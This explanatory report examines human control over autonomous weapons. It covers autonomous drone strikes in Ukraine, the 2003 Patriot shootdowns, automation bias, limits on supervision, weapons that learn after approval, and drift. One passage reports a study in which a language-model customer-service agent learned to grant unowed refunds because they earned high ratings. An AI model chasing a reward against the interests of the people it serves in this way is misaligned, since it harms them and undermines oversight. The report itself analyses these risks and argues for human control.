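Zavadska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* that one Ukrainian system for intercepting Russia's long-range Shahed attack drones automates 95 per cent of the interception and has worked in combat. This figure is a poor guide to human control because the remaining 5 per cent may or may not include the decision to attack. The target profile is at least easy, because a Shahed has a known shape, carries no crew and flies in a sky with little civilian traffic.

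CSIS concluded in its 2025 report that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield found, selected and engaged targets by itself. By May 2026, some reports suggested otherwise. According to *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown, an expert at the defence publisher Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of its Hornet drones towards a loosely defined area over 160 kilometres off, where AI steers them to whatever Russian military targets they come across. It is unclear from his description whether an operator with a working link confirms each target. If no person does, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon of much the same kind as the example drone.

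### The ten drones near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, *New Scientist* reported an earlier and more extreme case. *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) describes it as a test of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. The source, Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy that in 2024 ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and switched to a mode called "Terminator". The drones sent back no video and had no connection to anyone, according to *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Piloted drones inspected the scene afterwards, and the team concluded from what they showed that the ten had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck.

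The only evidence is one man's account, given two years after the event. He sells drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rule against autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. The drones could not record what they hit, and the front line was full of artillery and piloted drones, so bodies found later do not prove which weapon was responsible. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) qualifies its assessment of the story with "if true". The claim to be first is also uncertain. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone capable of autonomous attack, a year earlier, but it did not establish that the drone had killed anyone.

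If the account is accurate, the profile excluded almost nothing. Kokhanovskyy said the drones would kill everything they saw, so the only real limit was the area. Smith points out in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that a person in this arrangement approves an area on the map and whatever the machine recognises inside it, but cannot watch or veto an attack. The legality of such a mission would depend almost entirely on whether the commander was right that the area contained no civilians, medics or people trying to surrender.

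### The drones without antennas in Zaporizhzhia

There is far more physical evidence for the second case. Even before July's fatal strike in the city of Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainians had recovered a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, with no control antenna. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said it carried only a camera and a computer. He had previously seen that arrangement only on another Russian drone, the V2U. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* adds that the drone follows programmed waypoints and then searches for a target with its neural network.

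On 6 July about six such drones flew into Zaporizhzhia without transmitting. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded, killing three people sheltering there. *The New York Times* published an investigation on 24 August. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarises the findings: operators had sent the drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front, and the software then most likely aimed at propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes the targeting system as experimental.

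Investigators had several kinds of evidence, which do not all support the same conclusion:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, no radio signal | Nobody was steering the drone or could recall it | Whether software chose a target or flew to fixed coordinates |
| Camera and a small Nvidia computer | The drone could analyse images in flight | Which task the computer performed |
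| Terrain pictures in the unencrypted memory | The drone could navigate by sight | How it chose what to hit |
| Code naming types of target | The drone could match objects to a profile | Whether a match produced this particular attack |

The code is therefore the decisive evidence, but outsiders have only Ukrainian specialists' description of it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the *Times* reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, but that the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians doesn't appear in their article. Mediafax identifies the computer in the earlier find as a FlyCore board, whereas the *Times* found Nvidia modules, so Russia may have built more than one version.

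The attack's classification depends on what the operators chose. If they chose an area and left the software to look for anything that resembled a propane tank, the Molniya was an autonomous weapon. If they chose that petrol station as the target and the software only picked the point to strike, the weapon could count as semi-autonomous under the US definitions, and the deaths would have resulted from poor steering rather than poor target selection. The retellings support both readings. Hindustan Times writes that nobody designated a target, and Meduza that an operator programs the drone to fly towards "a specific target, such as a gas station". On either reading, people decided that fuel tanks in a city were worth attacking, and they did so when they loaded the profile.

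Similar drones seem to have become common since. In late October Beskrestnov said that Ukrainians detect dozens of them near Zaporizhzhia every day, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. He speaks for one side in the war, and one can't tell from the number of drones without a radio link how many select their own targets. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has acknowledged that Ukraine is also running tests in Crimea.

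### What a supervisor needs

None of the drones in these two cases had effective human supervision. Supervision can prevent a wrong attack only if the operator has enough time to judge the attack, information that does not come solely from the software, a communications link for giving orders, and a real option to refuse.

Time depends on geometry. A radar 15 metres above the sea first sees a missile flying at 5 metres from about 25 km away, because the curve of the Earth hides it until then. The missile needs 83 seconds to cover that distance at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, and 29 seconds at 850. The crew cannot use all of this. Let D be the distance at detection, d the distance at which the gun must open fire, v the missile's speed and s the time the software needs to form a track. The time left for a person is

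T = (D − d) / v − s.

In this hypothetical example, d is 2 km, s is six seconds (the time Britain's Rapier system needs from detection to launch), and an operator reviews one track in 20 seconds.

| | 300 m/s | 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From detection to impact | 83 s | 29 s |
| From detection until the missile is 2 km away | 77 s | 27 s |
| Left for a person (T) | 71 s | 21 s |
| Complete reviews possible | 3 | 1 |

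An operator can check one fast missile with a second to spare, but cannot also check another that arrives at the same moment. Russia's S-400 can reportedly engage more than 36 targets at once, and reviewing 36 targets at 20 seconds each would take twelve minutes. Navies therefore have people decide earlier, by switching to automatic mode when they expect an attack. They then judge the situation as a whole, and can stop the gun but not examine each shot.

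An operator can also run out of time when no single attack is urgent. Suppose one person supervises 40 drones and each proposes an attack every ten minutes. Four proposals arrive every minute, and if each takes 20 seconds to review, they create 80 seconds of work a minute. If the drones need approval to attack, the backlog grows by one proposal a minute and reaches 60 after an hour, by which time many of the targets will have moved. If the drones attack unless the operator vetoes, one attack in four goes ahead without review. The operator can keep up by cutting each review to 15 seconds, but then has no pause between reviews and is less likely to notice, for example, an ambulance behind a targeted truck.

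Thirty drones would fill the operator's time exactly, but even that is too many, because proposals arrive in clusters. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait before a review begins. If proposals come at random and every review takes r seconds, the wait is

W = ρr / (2(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the share of the operator's time that reviews take up. With 20 drones, ρ is two-thirds and the wait averages 20 seconds. With 27 drones, ρ is 0.9 and the wait is 90 seconds, in which a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels 900 metres. Adding seven drones more than quadruples the delay.

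Operators need information as much as time. An operator who sees only a red box labeled "launcher" cannot check the software's identification. A second sensor, a map of known hospitals or a colleague who can see the road would provide an independent check. A working communications link must carry this information to the operator and the order back to the weapon. The operator also needs a real option to refuse, which depends partly on what the weapon does by default when nobody answers and partly on whether commanders punish hesitation more than mistakes.

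### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US air-defence system that can stop aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its crew must approve each engagement in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the inquiries that followed documented in unusual detail how supervision failed.

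On 23 March a US battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait and killed both airmen. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad, covering missiles from all over the world and not only those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because the jet's equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had no direct contact with its headquarters and no wider picture of the air traffic. The crew had about a minute to decide, believed it was under attack, and fired.

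The board concluded that if the crew had held its fire, the jet's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it. The crew had completed its training, but this had concentrated on recognising generic threats and gave little practice in spotting false alarms. The operators had a minute and the authority to refuse, but no independent information that would have given them a reason to.

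On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had falsely shown the crew a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the battery's headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready, and because the battery was in automatic mode, the missiles then fired without anyone deciding to shoot. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned him that a radar had locked onto him. He attacked the radar, which turned out to belong to a Patriot battery, but killed no one.

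The Defense Science Board, the Pentagon advisory committee that later argued against using levels of autonomy, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It criticised the system's identification equipment, the poor exchange of information between units and Patriot's largely automatic operation. Patriot's designers had built it for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq its batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

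Those numbers amount to about 4,500 flights for each missile, a ratio at which even very good software is unreliable. Suppose that every flight passed within range of a battery, though many never came near one, and that the software mistook only one aircraft in a thousand for a missile, an invented error rate. It would raise four or five false alarms for each real one, so an operator who saw the missile symbol should have thought it about 80 per cent likely to be wrong. But a crew that trains mainly on simulated attacks, in which nearly every symbol is a missile, learns to expect the symbol to be right.

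### How readily people defer to software

The Patriot crews were under fire, so their decisions alone cannot show how much of the failure came from trust in the computer. Experiments can separate automation bias from fear and confusion.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest such test in a military setting and published it in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They recruited representative samples totaling 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, described as more or less competent, and all could change their answer. This let Horowitz and Kahn measure how often people changed their answer after receiving advice, and whether the source of the advice mattered.

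People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and a description of the adviser as highly competent also affected the answers. The result is awkward for armed forces that plan to give operators a short course on their new software, since such a course could leave them with just enough knowledge to over-rely on it.

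A second study from 2024, by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, used an imagined scenario with higher stakes. Participants saw images in quick succession, judged whether each target was an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, though they didn't know this. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell well below what they had achieved alone.

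Both experiments used civilians with minutes of practice and nothing real at risk, so the rates may not apply to trained crews. Professional operators have deeper knowledge, which should help, based on Horowitz and Kahn's results. But they also work long shifts with systems that are nearly always right, which gives them more reason to stop checking.

### Whether better design can make supervision work

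Some specialists draw a hopeful conclusion from this record. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, argued after 2003 that the army had automated the system without rethinking its operators' role. He wanted crews to control the automation actively, and training that built real expertise instead of routine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 paper by Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, makes a related case by comparing Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's system for directing a warship's defences. The technology is broadly similar, but the two services differ in how much they rely on automatic operation and how they prepare crews for it. If an organisation's practices can teach people to over-trust a machine, better practices can presumably prevent it.

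In July 1988 the Aegis-equipped cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending as if to attack. The operators should have believed the computer. The case supports better displays, because the crew had to work out from changing numbers whether the aircraft was going up or down. It also weakens the case for simply making operators more sceptical, since they need to know when the software is likely to be right.

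Workload is the easiest problem to fix on paper. Give the 40 drones two operators with 20 each, and the average wait falls to 20 seconds. Whether that saves anyone depends on what the operators do with the time. Suppose that 5 per cent of the 240 proposals in an hour are wrong, which makes 12:

| | Operator catches 80% of errors reviewed | Operator catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, a quarter of attacks unreviewed | 4.8 wrong attacks an hour | 9.3 |
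| Two operators, every attack reviewed | 2.4 | 8.4 |

The rates are invented, but the pattern holds widely. A second operator halves the errors if both people check carefully, but barely changes them if both tend to agree with the machine. Extra staff are worth paying for only if operators also have training and independent information. Adding staff also removes part of the reason for buying autonomous weapons, which is to let a few people control many machines.

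The evidence is stronger for training, provided it is thorough and includes false alarms at roughly the rate a crew will meet in war. The Tornado inquiry identified this gap in training, and Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a brief introduction would not close it. Displays can help an operator see why the software made a match and how certain the match is, but not facts that no sensor collected, such as the identity of an aircraft whose equipment has failed.

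None of these measures lengthens the 21 seconds that a fast missile leaves for a response. Supervision of defensive guns is tolerable mainly because the target profile is narrow, few civilians approach a warship at missile speed, and a sailor can stop the gun after a mistake. An offensive drone searching roads for vehicles has a broader target profile and is more likely to encounter civilians, and its operator cannot stop it when the enemy jams its link. No screen design would have helped with the Molniya, because it had no operator.

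Good training also depends on the weapon's decision rule staying the same, because crews learn from practice where the software tends to fail. If they know that it mistakes descending jets for missiles, for instance, they can reject the proposals that result from that error.

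## How a weapon can change after it has been approved

A crew's knowledge of a weapon's mistakes can go out of date after one software update, or after one flight if the weapon learns in the air. The table lists the four ways an approved weapon can change, starting with the one that depends most on people.

| Kind of change | Data that go in | What changes | Who approves it | What comes out | Status in weapons |
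|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining by engineers | Recordings that engineers choose | Weights, threshold, sometimes code | Engineers and testers, version by version | A new frozen version | In service |
| Fleet retraining | Recordings from many drones' missions | Mostly weights | People approve the routine, and may approve each version | One frozen version for the fleet, between missions | Data pooling in use; automatic sharing of updates in development |
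| Learning during a mission | The weapon's own sensor data and results | Weights and threshold | Nobody at the time; people approved the objective and method earlier | A slightly different rule after each result | In service for steering a bomb; only proposed for choosing targets |
| Self-redesign | The system's own code and test results | Objective, structure or learning method | Nobody, change by change | A system built differently | None publicly known; tested in civilian research |

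In offline learning, people retrain a weapon, or a whole fleet, only between flights. Such a weapon is still a pre-set task system, because its rule stays fixed while it is in use. A weapon that learns during a mission (online learning) is self-optimising, and one that redesigns itself is self-evolving.

### The update rule

In the formula from the first section, a weapon attacks if f(x, w) ≥ t. Suppose the score f(x, w) is a forecast of the reward from attacking, and the reward r is 1 if the munition destroys an air-defence vehicle and 0 if it doesn't. After each attack, the software compares the forecast with the result and corrects the weights:

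w_new = w + α (r − f(x, w)) x.

The learning rate, α, sets how far a single result can move the weights. The term in brackets is the forecast error, and multiplying it by x applies most of the correction to the weights of the features that were strongest in that sensor reading. This version works when the score is a simple weighted sum. In a neural network, a measure of how strongly each weight affected the score replaces x.

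Suppose the self-optimising example drone uses only two features. Shape is 1 for a perfect match with a launcher, and heat is 1 for a warm engine and −1 for a cold one. With α at 0.25 and the threshold at 0.3, the drone attacks two cold decoys of perfect shape and earns nothing for either:

| | Weight on shape | Weight on heat | Score, cold launcher or decoy | Score, warm launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
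| At take-off | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| After the first decoy | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| After the second decoy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The drone now ignores cold decoys and still attacks warm launchers, but its score for a warm lorry with a shape value of 0.2 has risen from 0.16 to 0.4, which is above the threshold.

Air-combat researchers train agents in simulators by rewarding them. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2023), in *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, describe a simulated fighter aircraft whose rewards are based on operational metrics. They expected contests between copies of the agent to produce tactics nobody had seen before, although people still decide what earns a reward.

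The four kinds of change differ in which parts of the formula can vary while the weapon is in use:

| | Retraining between flights, by engineers or across a fleet | Learning during a mission | Self-redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights w and threshold t | Fixed | Can change | Can change |
| Definition of the reward r (the objective) | Fixed | Fixed | Can change |
| Form of the score f (the structure) | Fixed | Fixed | Can change |
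| Learning rate α and the update rule itself (the learning method) | Fixed | Fixed | Can change |

Engineers can change anything in the table while the weapon is on the ground, but they freeze all of it again before the next flight.

### Retraining by engineers: the X-62A

The best-documented military case is Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It began with software that flew simulated F-16s. In December 2022, the developers uploaded their software to the X-62A, a modified F-16, and flew it several times over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

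The team had made 21 test flights by September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, or about 4,800 a flight. The line count is a rough measure of how much the jet's behaviour changed, because retraining can replace every weight in a network without altering a line of code.

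In September 2023 the AI-flown X-62A spent two weeks in practice dogfights with an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The jets flew at up to 1,200 miles per hour and came within 2,000 feet of each other. Two pilots in the X-62A's cockpit monitored the system and switched between AI agents, but never had to take over. The flights are evidence that a team can revise such software many times and still fly it safely with pilots ready to intervene. They don't show that the AI fights better than a person, because officials declined to say how often it beat the human pilot, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Earlier agents had won all five simulated fights against human pilots, but their developers had not yet trained them to follow safety rules, including limits that prevent damage to the jet.

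The team also learned to upload new software to the jet, sometimes during a flight. This still counts as retraining by engineers, because people produced the new version and chose to install it.

Accounts differ on how quickly engineers can revise such software. The AACO team also tests AI agents on the X-62A. An official quoted by AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, said the team can fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours, largely thanks to the jet's safety trip system. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes assessing such software as slow, because teams run simulations with the software alone and then with real hardware before any live flight. Both could be true if a small revision can fly the same day but a new agent has to go through every stage. The paper also notes that the X-62A work did not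 include real-world sensors or uncooperative adversaries. Revising software that identifies targets could therefore take much longer than revising software that flies a jet.

### Fleet retraining: combat data from Ukraine

Fleet retraining uses data that many drones have recorded. Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, a platform for training drone software, holds more than 5 million annotated battlefield frames and sensor data on millions of detected objects. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that most of this comes from DELTA, the country's battle-management system. The objects include infantry, tanks, artillery and Shahed drones, so developers can use the data to train software that recognises people.

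In September 2026 Britain's defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. The companies must work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the data. Ukraine also anonymises the recordings and delays their release to protect soldiers still fighting, so a model trained on them always lags somewhat behind events at the front.

Other developers want combat data too. The US firm Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026). Russia's defence ministry has announced a similar platform, which more than 40 organisations have joined, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026).

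The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* describes datasets that Ukraine constantly updates, but neither it nor Livingstone reports how often anyone installs a new model on drones in service, or who approves it. We therefore can't conclude from the size of these datasets that armies routinely retrain the drones they already have.

Footage may also be too sensitive or too bulky to move. Federated learning, a method of training one model in several places, avoids the problem. Each base trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends only the resulting weights to a central server. In the usual method, the server averages them in proportion to the number of recordings at each base:

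w_new = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …).

If one base has 9,000 pictures and another has 1,000, the first base's weights count for 90 per cent of the average. The people who approve the combined model can test how it behaves but may not be able to inspect the pictures it learned from.

The headline of Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* overstates what the article reports. The article describes a partnership between two companies, Scaleout and AI Verse, that combines federated learning with computer-generated training images. Scaleout is investigating the method for networks of drones and sensors in a project under a NATO scheme. The article relies mainly on the companies' own claims and notes that nobody has independently verified the performance gains.

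The civilian car industry shows the whole update cycle more clearly. *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)* (Pilly, 2019), a presentation from the American research company HRL Laboratories, describes how a self-driving car uploads a log of what led up to a crash or to handing control to a person. Engineers then retrain the shared model, test all its core capabilities and send an update to the fleet several weeks later. Pilly called this unsustainable without automated continual learning, which HRL was developing under a DARPA contract.

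### Learning during a mission

Engineers let an aircraft learn during flight as early as 2006. NASA's NF-15B test jet carried a neural network that adjusted the jet's flight-control gains, which set how strongly the controls respond. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* records that engineers introduced failures through the control system while the network learned in real time to change how the aircraft handled.

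Adaptive controllers of this type can come with a mathematical proof that the aircraft's deviation from its intended motion and the controller's weights will stay within bounds. The proof is possible because instruments measure the deviation continuously. A weapon has no similar instrument to measure during flight how far its choice of target departs from what the law requires.

One weapon in service, the laser version of the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), adapts in a similarly narrow way. The JDAM is a bomb with a satellite guidance kit, and the laser version can also hit moving targets. IEEE CSS (2019), a professional society of control engineers, describes an adaptive controller in the laser version that supplements the normal flight controls and engages only if the bomb begins to deviate from its expected behaviour. The controller changes how the bomb steers, but a person still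 chooses the target. It allowed Boeing to develop the laser version without expensive wind-tunnel tests. The US Air Force has used the 500-pound version in combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Laser Guidance Kit Tested on 2,000-Pound JDAM*.

DARPA (2019) complained that machine-learning systems stay fixed after training and cannot react to unforeseen circumstances in the field. Adding new information meant taking a system offline and retraining it, which DARPA called long and arduous. Its Lifelong Learning Machines programme (L2M) set out to build systems that would learn while they worked, within safety limits, and keep their earlier skills.

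Keeping old skills is difficult, because the weights that store them may change when a system learns a new one. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. Pilly reported an experiment in which a network learned to predict the next frame of six Atari games, one game after another. Its error on earlier games rose by 134 per cent. When the researchers mixed replays of the old games into the training, the error rose by less than 2 per cent. For a drone, the equivalent would be learning to recognise a new decoy without losing the ability to recognise an ambulance.

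*A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) used five systems produced by L2M to develop a common set of measures. All five worked in simulators, and none was a weapon. One navigated drones, one played the strategy game StarCraft 2, one drove cars and motorcycles, one searched buildings, and one explored an open world. Under the paper's criteria, a lifelong learner must keep learning through a changing series of tasks, use old knowledge on new ones, and do so for an arbitrarily long life with limited memory and time.

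Thomas (2026) reports in *Synthetic and federated training* that armies are increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning for drones. The researcher Ayeza Areej notes in *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (Homeland Security Newswire) that neither the reported attack by ten Ukrainian "Terminator" drones nor the fatal strike in Zaporizhzhia involved software that was already adapting to battlefield data.

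### Self-redesign in civilian research

Research on programs that redesign themselves goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its code only after proving that the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test of each change. Their system writes software, so it can also edit its own code.

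The first version combined a frozen language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The system then repeated a cycle:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
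4. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to more tasks and joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first version. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The system had improved the code around the language model. The new code could, for instance, edit part of a file without replacing all of it, and make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The same frozen model powered the first and last versions, so although it had probably seen SWE-bench problems during its training, that is unlikely to explain the gain. When the researchers swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved code scored 59.5 per cent and the original code 19 per cent.

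Some versions scored worse than the versions they were built from but led to better ones later. A researcher can accept that in a sealed test environment, but a weapon that had to get worse before it improved might do so while operating over a town, where its errors could kill people.

The machine changed its structure but not the weights of its language model, which is roughly the reverse of what the self-optimising drone does. It could not change its objective, which was a higher test score, or the procedure for choosing parents. People supplied the test tasks and the isolated computers it ran on, and they monitored its changes. One run took about two weeks.

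*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that gives the program more control over its own improvement. In the original machine, a hand-written step produced the instructions for each improvement. The successor combines the part that solves tasks and the part that makes improvements in a single program that can edit both. In five runs, the program's typical score on Polyglot rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, a gain similar to the original's, although nobody had tailored it to programming.

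In the Hyperagents experiment most relevant to weapons, the program had to write reward functions, the formulas that define r, for training a simulated four-legged robot. During development, it wrote rewards for walking forward. In the final test, it had to write a reward for raising the robot's body as high as possible. Its median score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.348 for a reward that directly measured height. The program's rewards usually led the robot to jump, whereas rewards from a hand-customised version of the earlier machine often left the robot standing tall. Software can therefore write an objective for another learning system, and sometimes a better one than the obvious choice. But people had specified the task in words and chosen the measure of success.

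The same program also learned to predict whether conferences would accept research papers. Its accuracy rose from zero to 71 per cent, but this exaggerates the gain because the first version had failed to give its answers in the required format. The program did not do significantly better than the hand-customised version on either the robot task or the paper task. The researchers say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. In their main experiments, the program did not control the language models, the tasks, the scoring or the choice of parents.

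The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors that change different parts of the process. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates a version's value from its whole family of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent alters its own tools while working on a task. Of these systems, Live-SWE-Agent is the closest to a weapon that redesigns itself during a mission, although it works on software problems. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) counts another system, Gödel Agent, among those that can edit their own method of improvement. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), keeping such systems improving and preventing them from degenerating becomes a challenge as they become more open-ended.

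It would be hard for the example drone to improve itself this way. The Darwin Gödel Machine tried promising versions on at least 60 tasks, each with a test that showed whether the solution worked. If the drone carried six munitions, it would need ten flights to get 60 results, and smoke or a burning decoy could make some of them wrong. It could use a simulator instead, but people would have to build one that resembled the battlefield closely enough.

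### A claim about self-improving guidance software

Dobrin and Chmiel, whose company sells the ARYA system described earlier, make the main public claim that could contradict this picture. They call ARYA self-improving and say customers already use it in several fields, including defence guidance. They say the software proposes a change to itself, predicts the effect, checks the change with automated proofs and tests, and then releases it gradually.

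Even if all this is true, it does not amount to a self-evolving weapon, because the learning models in the guidance version only advise a person. Dobrin and Chmiel do not show that any fielded weapon has used the self-improvement cycle to change how it selects or attacks targets. A secret programme could still exist, since a government would have good reason to hide one.

### Whether weapons need to learn in the field

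The military case for learning in the field is that an enemy adapts. It can jam a new frequency, put heaters in its decoys or bring in a vehicle missing from the training images. A fixed model keeps making the same mistake until someone replaces it, and a jammed drone can't contact its operator or receive an update.

The number of hits an army loses depends on how long the replacement takes. Suppose it fires 50 munitions a day and 70 per cent of them hit real targets, until new decoys cut the share to 40 per cent. The army then loses 15 hits for each day of delay. If retraining takes three weeks, as it might with a cycle like the one Pilly described for cars, the army loses 315 hits. If engineers can do it in two days, the army loses 30. Faster retraining, still with human approval, would therefore prevent about nine-tenths of the loss. Learning during missions could save at most the remaining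 30 hits, and in practice fewer, because each drone would have to waste munitions on decoys before it learned to avoid them.

The AACO team made updates within hours, which suggests that a two-day cycle is technically possible, but the X-62A flies with safety pilots on board and has no real targets to identify. An army would also have to collect pictures of the decoys, label them and test the new model before releasing it. If the army skipped the tests to save time, the person approving the model would have little basis for judging it.

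Approved updates are too slow if the enemy changes its methods every few hours or during a single flight. Jamming can change in seconds, but a drone can respond by changing its radio frequency or navigating by camera, without altering its rule for selecting targets. Engineers can also load several tested recognisers before launch and let the drone switch between them, which keeps it a pre-set task system. The case for letting a weapon learn what to attack is therefore strongest when the enemy's equipment changes faster than people can collect data and test a new model, and no recogniser already on board can cope. In those conditions, however, nobody has been able to test what the weapon will learn.

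## Why a self-optimising weapon can drift from what was approved

Drift is a growing gap between how a system behaves now and how it behaved when people tested and approved it. It can occur without a software fault or a change in the commander's orders. Engineers test the self-optimising drone's rule on the ground, but from its first attack onwards the drone follows a slightly different one. Some of the changes will be improvements.

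Small changes matter because targets are rare. Suppose that 2 per cent of the vehicles the example drone sees are targets, that it recognises 95 per cent of them, and that it mistakes 1 per cent of other vehicles for targets. All these numbers are invented. Let p be the share of vehicles that are targets, s the share of targets the drone recognises, and m the share of other vehicles it mistakes for targets. The share of flagged vehicles that are real targets is then

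ps / (ps + (1 − p)m).

The table shows what happens over 1,000 vehicles if learning raises m to 3 per cent.

| | m = 1% | m = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged, out of 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Other vehicles flagged, out of 980 | about 10 | about 29 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are real targets | about 66% | about 39% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 98.9% | 97.0% |

Most of the vehicle flags are now mistakes, yet overall accuracy has fallen by only two percentage points. An official who saw only the bottom row might not notice a problem. At least five causes can produce this kind of change, and each leaves different signs.

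### An objective that leaves something out

The update rule moves the weights towards whatever earns a reward. Anything people care about that the reward omits affects the weights only by coincidence. The example drone's objective is to destroy the most air-defence vehicles per munition. Suppose the enemy puts its decoys in open fields and hides real launchers beside farmhouses. If the software can take the surroundings into account, it will learn that an apparent launcher is more likely to be real if a building is nearby. The drone will then favour launchers next to homes. This will raise both its hit rate and the expected harm to civilians, so the warning sign is a change in where it attacks rather than a drop in measured performance.

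Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, saw a similar failure in a simulated customer-service agent. The agent, a language model, stored its past conversations with customers' ratings and consulted them in later ones. The researchers tested it every ten rounds for 100 rounds. It was stable at first, then abruptly became much less safe at round 60. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The ratings didn't reflect the company's interest in refusing refunds it didn't owe. A long stable record is therefore weak evidence that an agent will stay safe, because one rewarded event can be enough to change its behaviour.

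### Conditions unlike the training data

Any recogniser makes more mistakes in unfamiliar conditions. A learning weapon also adapts its recognition rule to those conditions and carries the changed rule to the next place. Suppose the drone keeps its weights between flights and spends several flights over a closed military road, where nearly every large vehicle with a warm engine belongs to an air-defence unit. It learns to rely more on heat, which works well there. Over a road with buses, the same weights would lead it to mistake buses for air-defence vehicles. Such errors would cluster by place, weather or time of day, and would appear soon after the drone moved to a new area.

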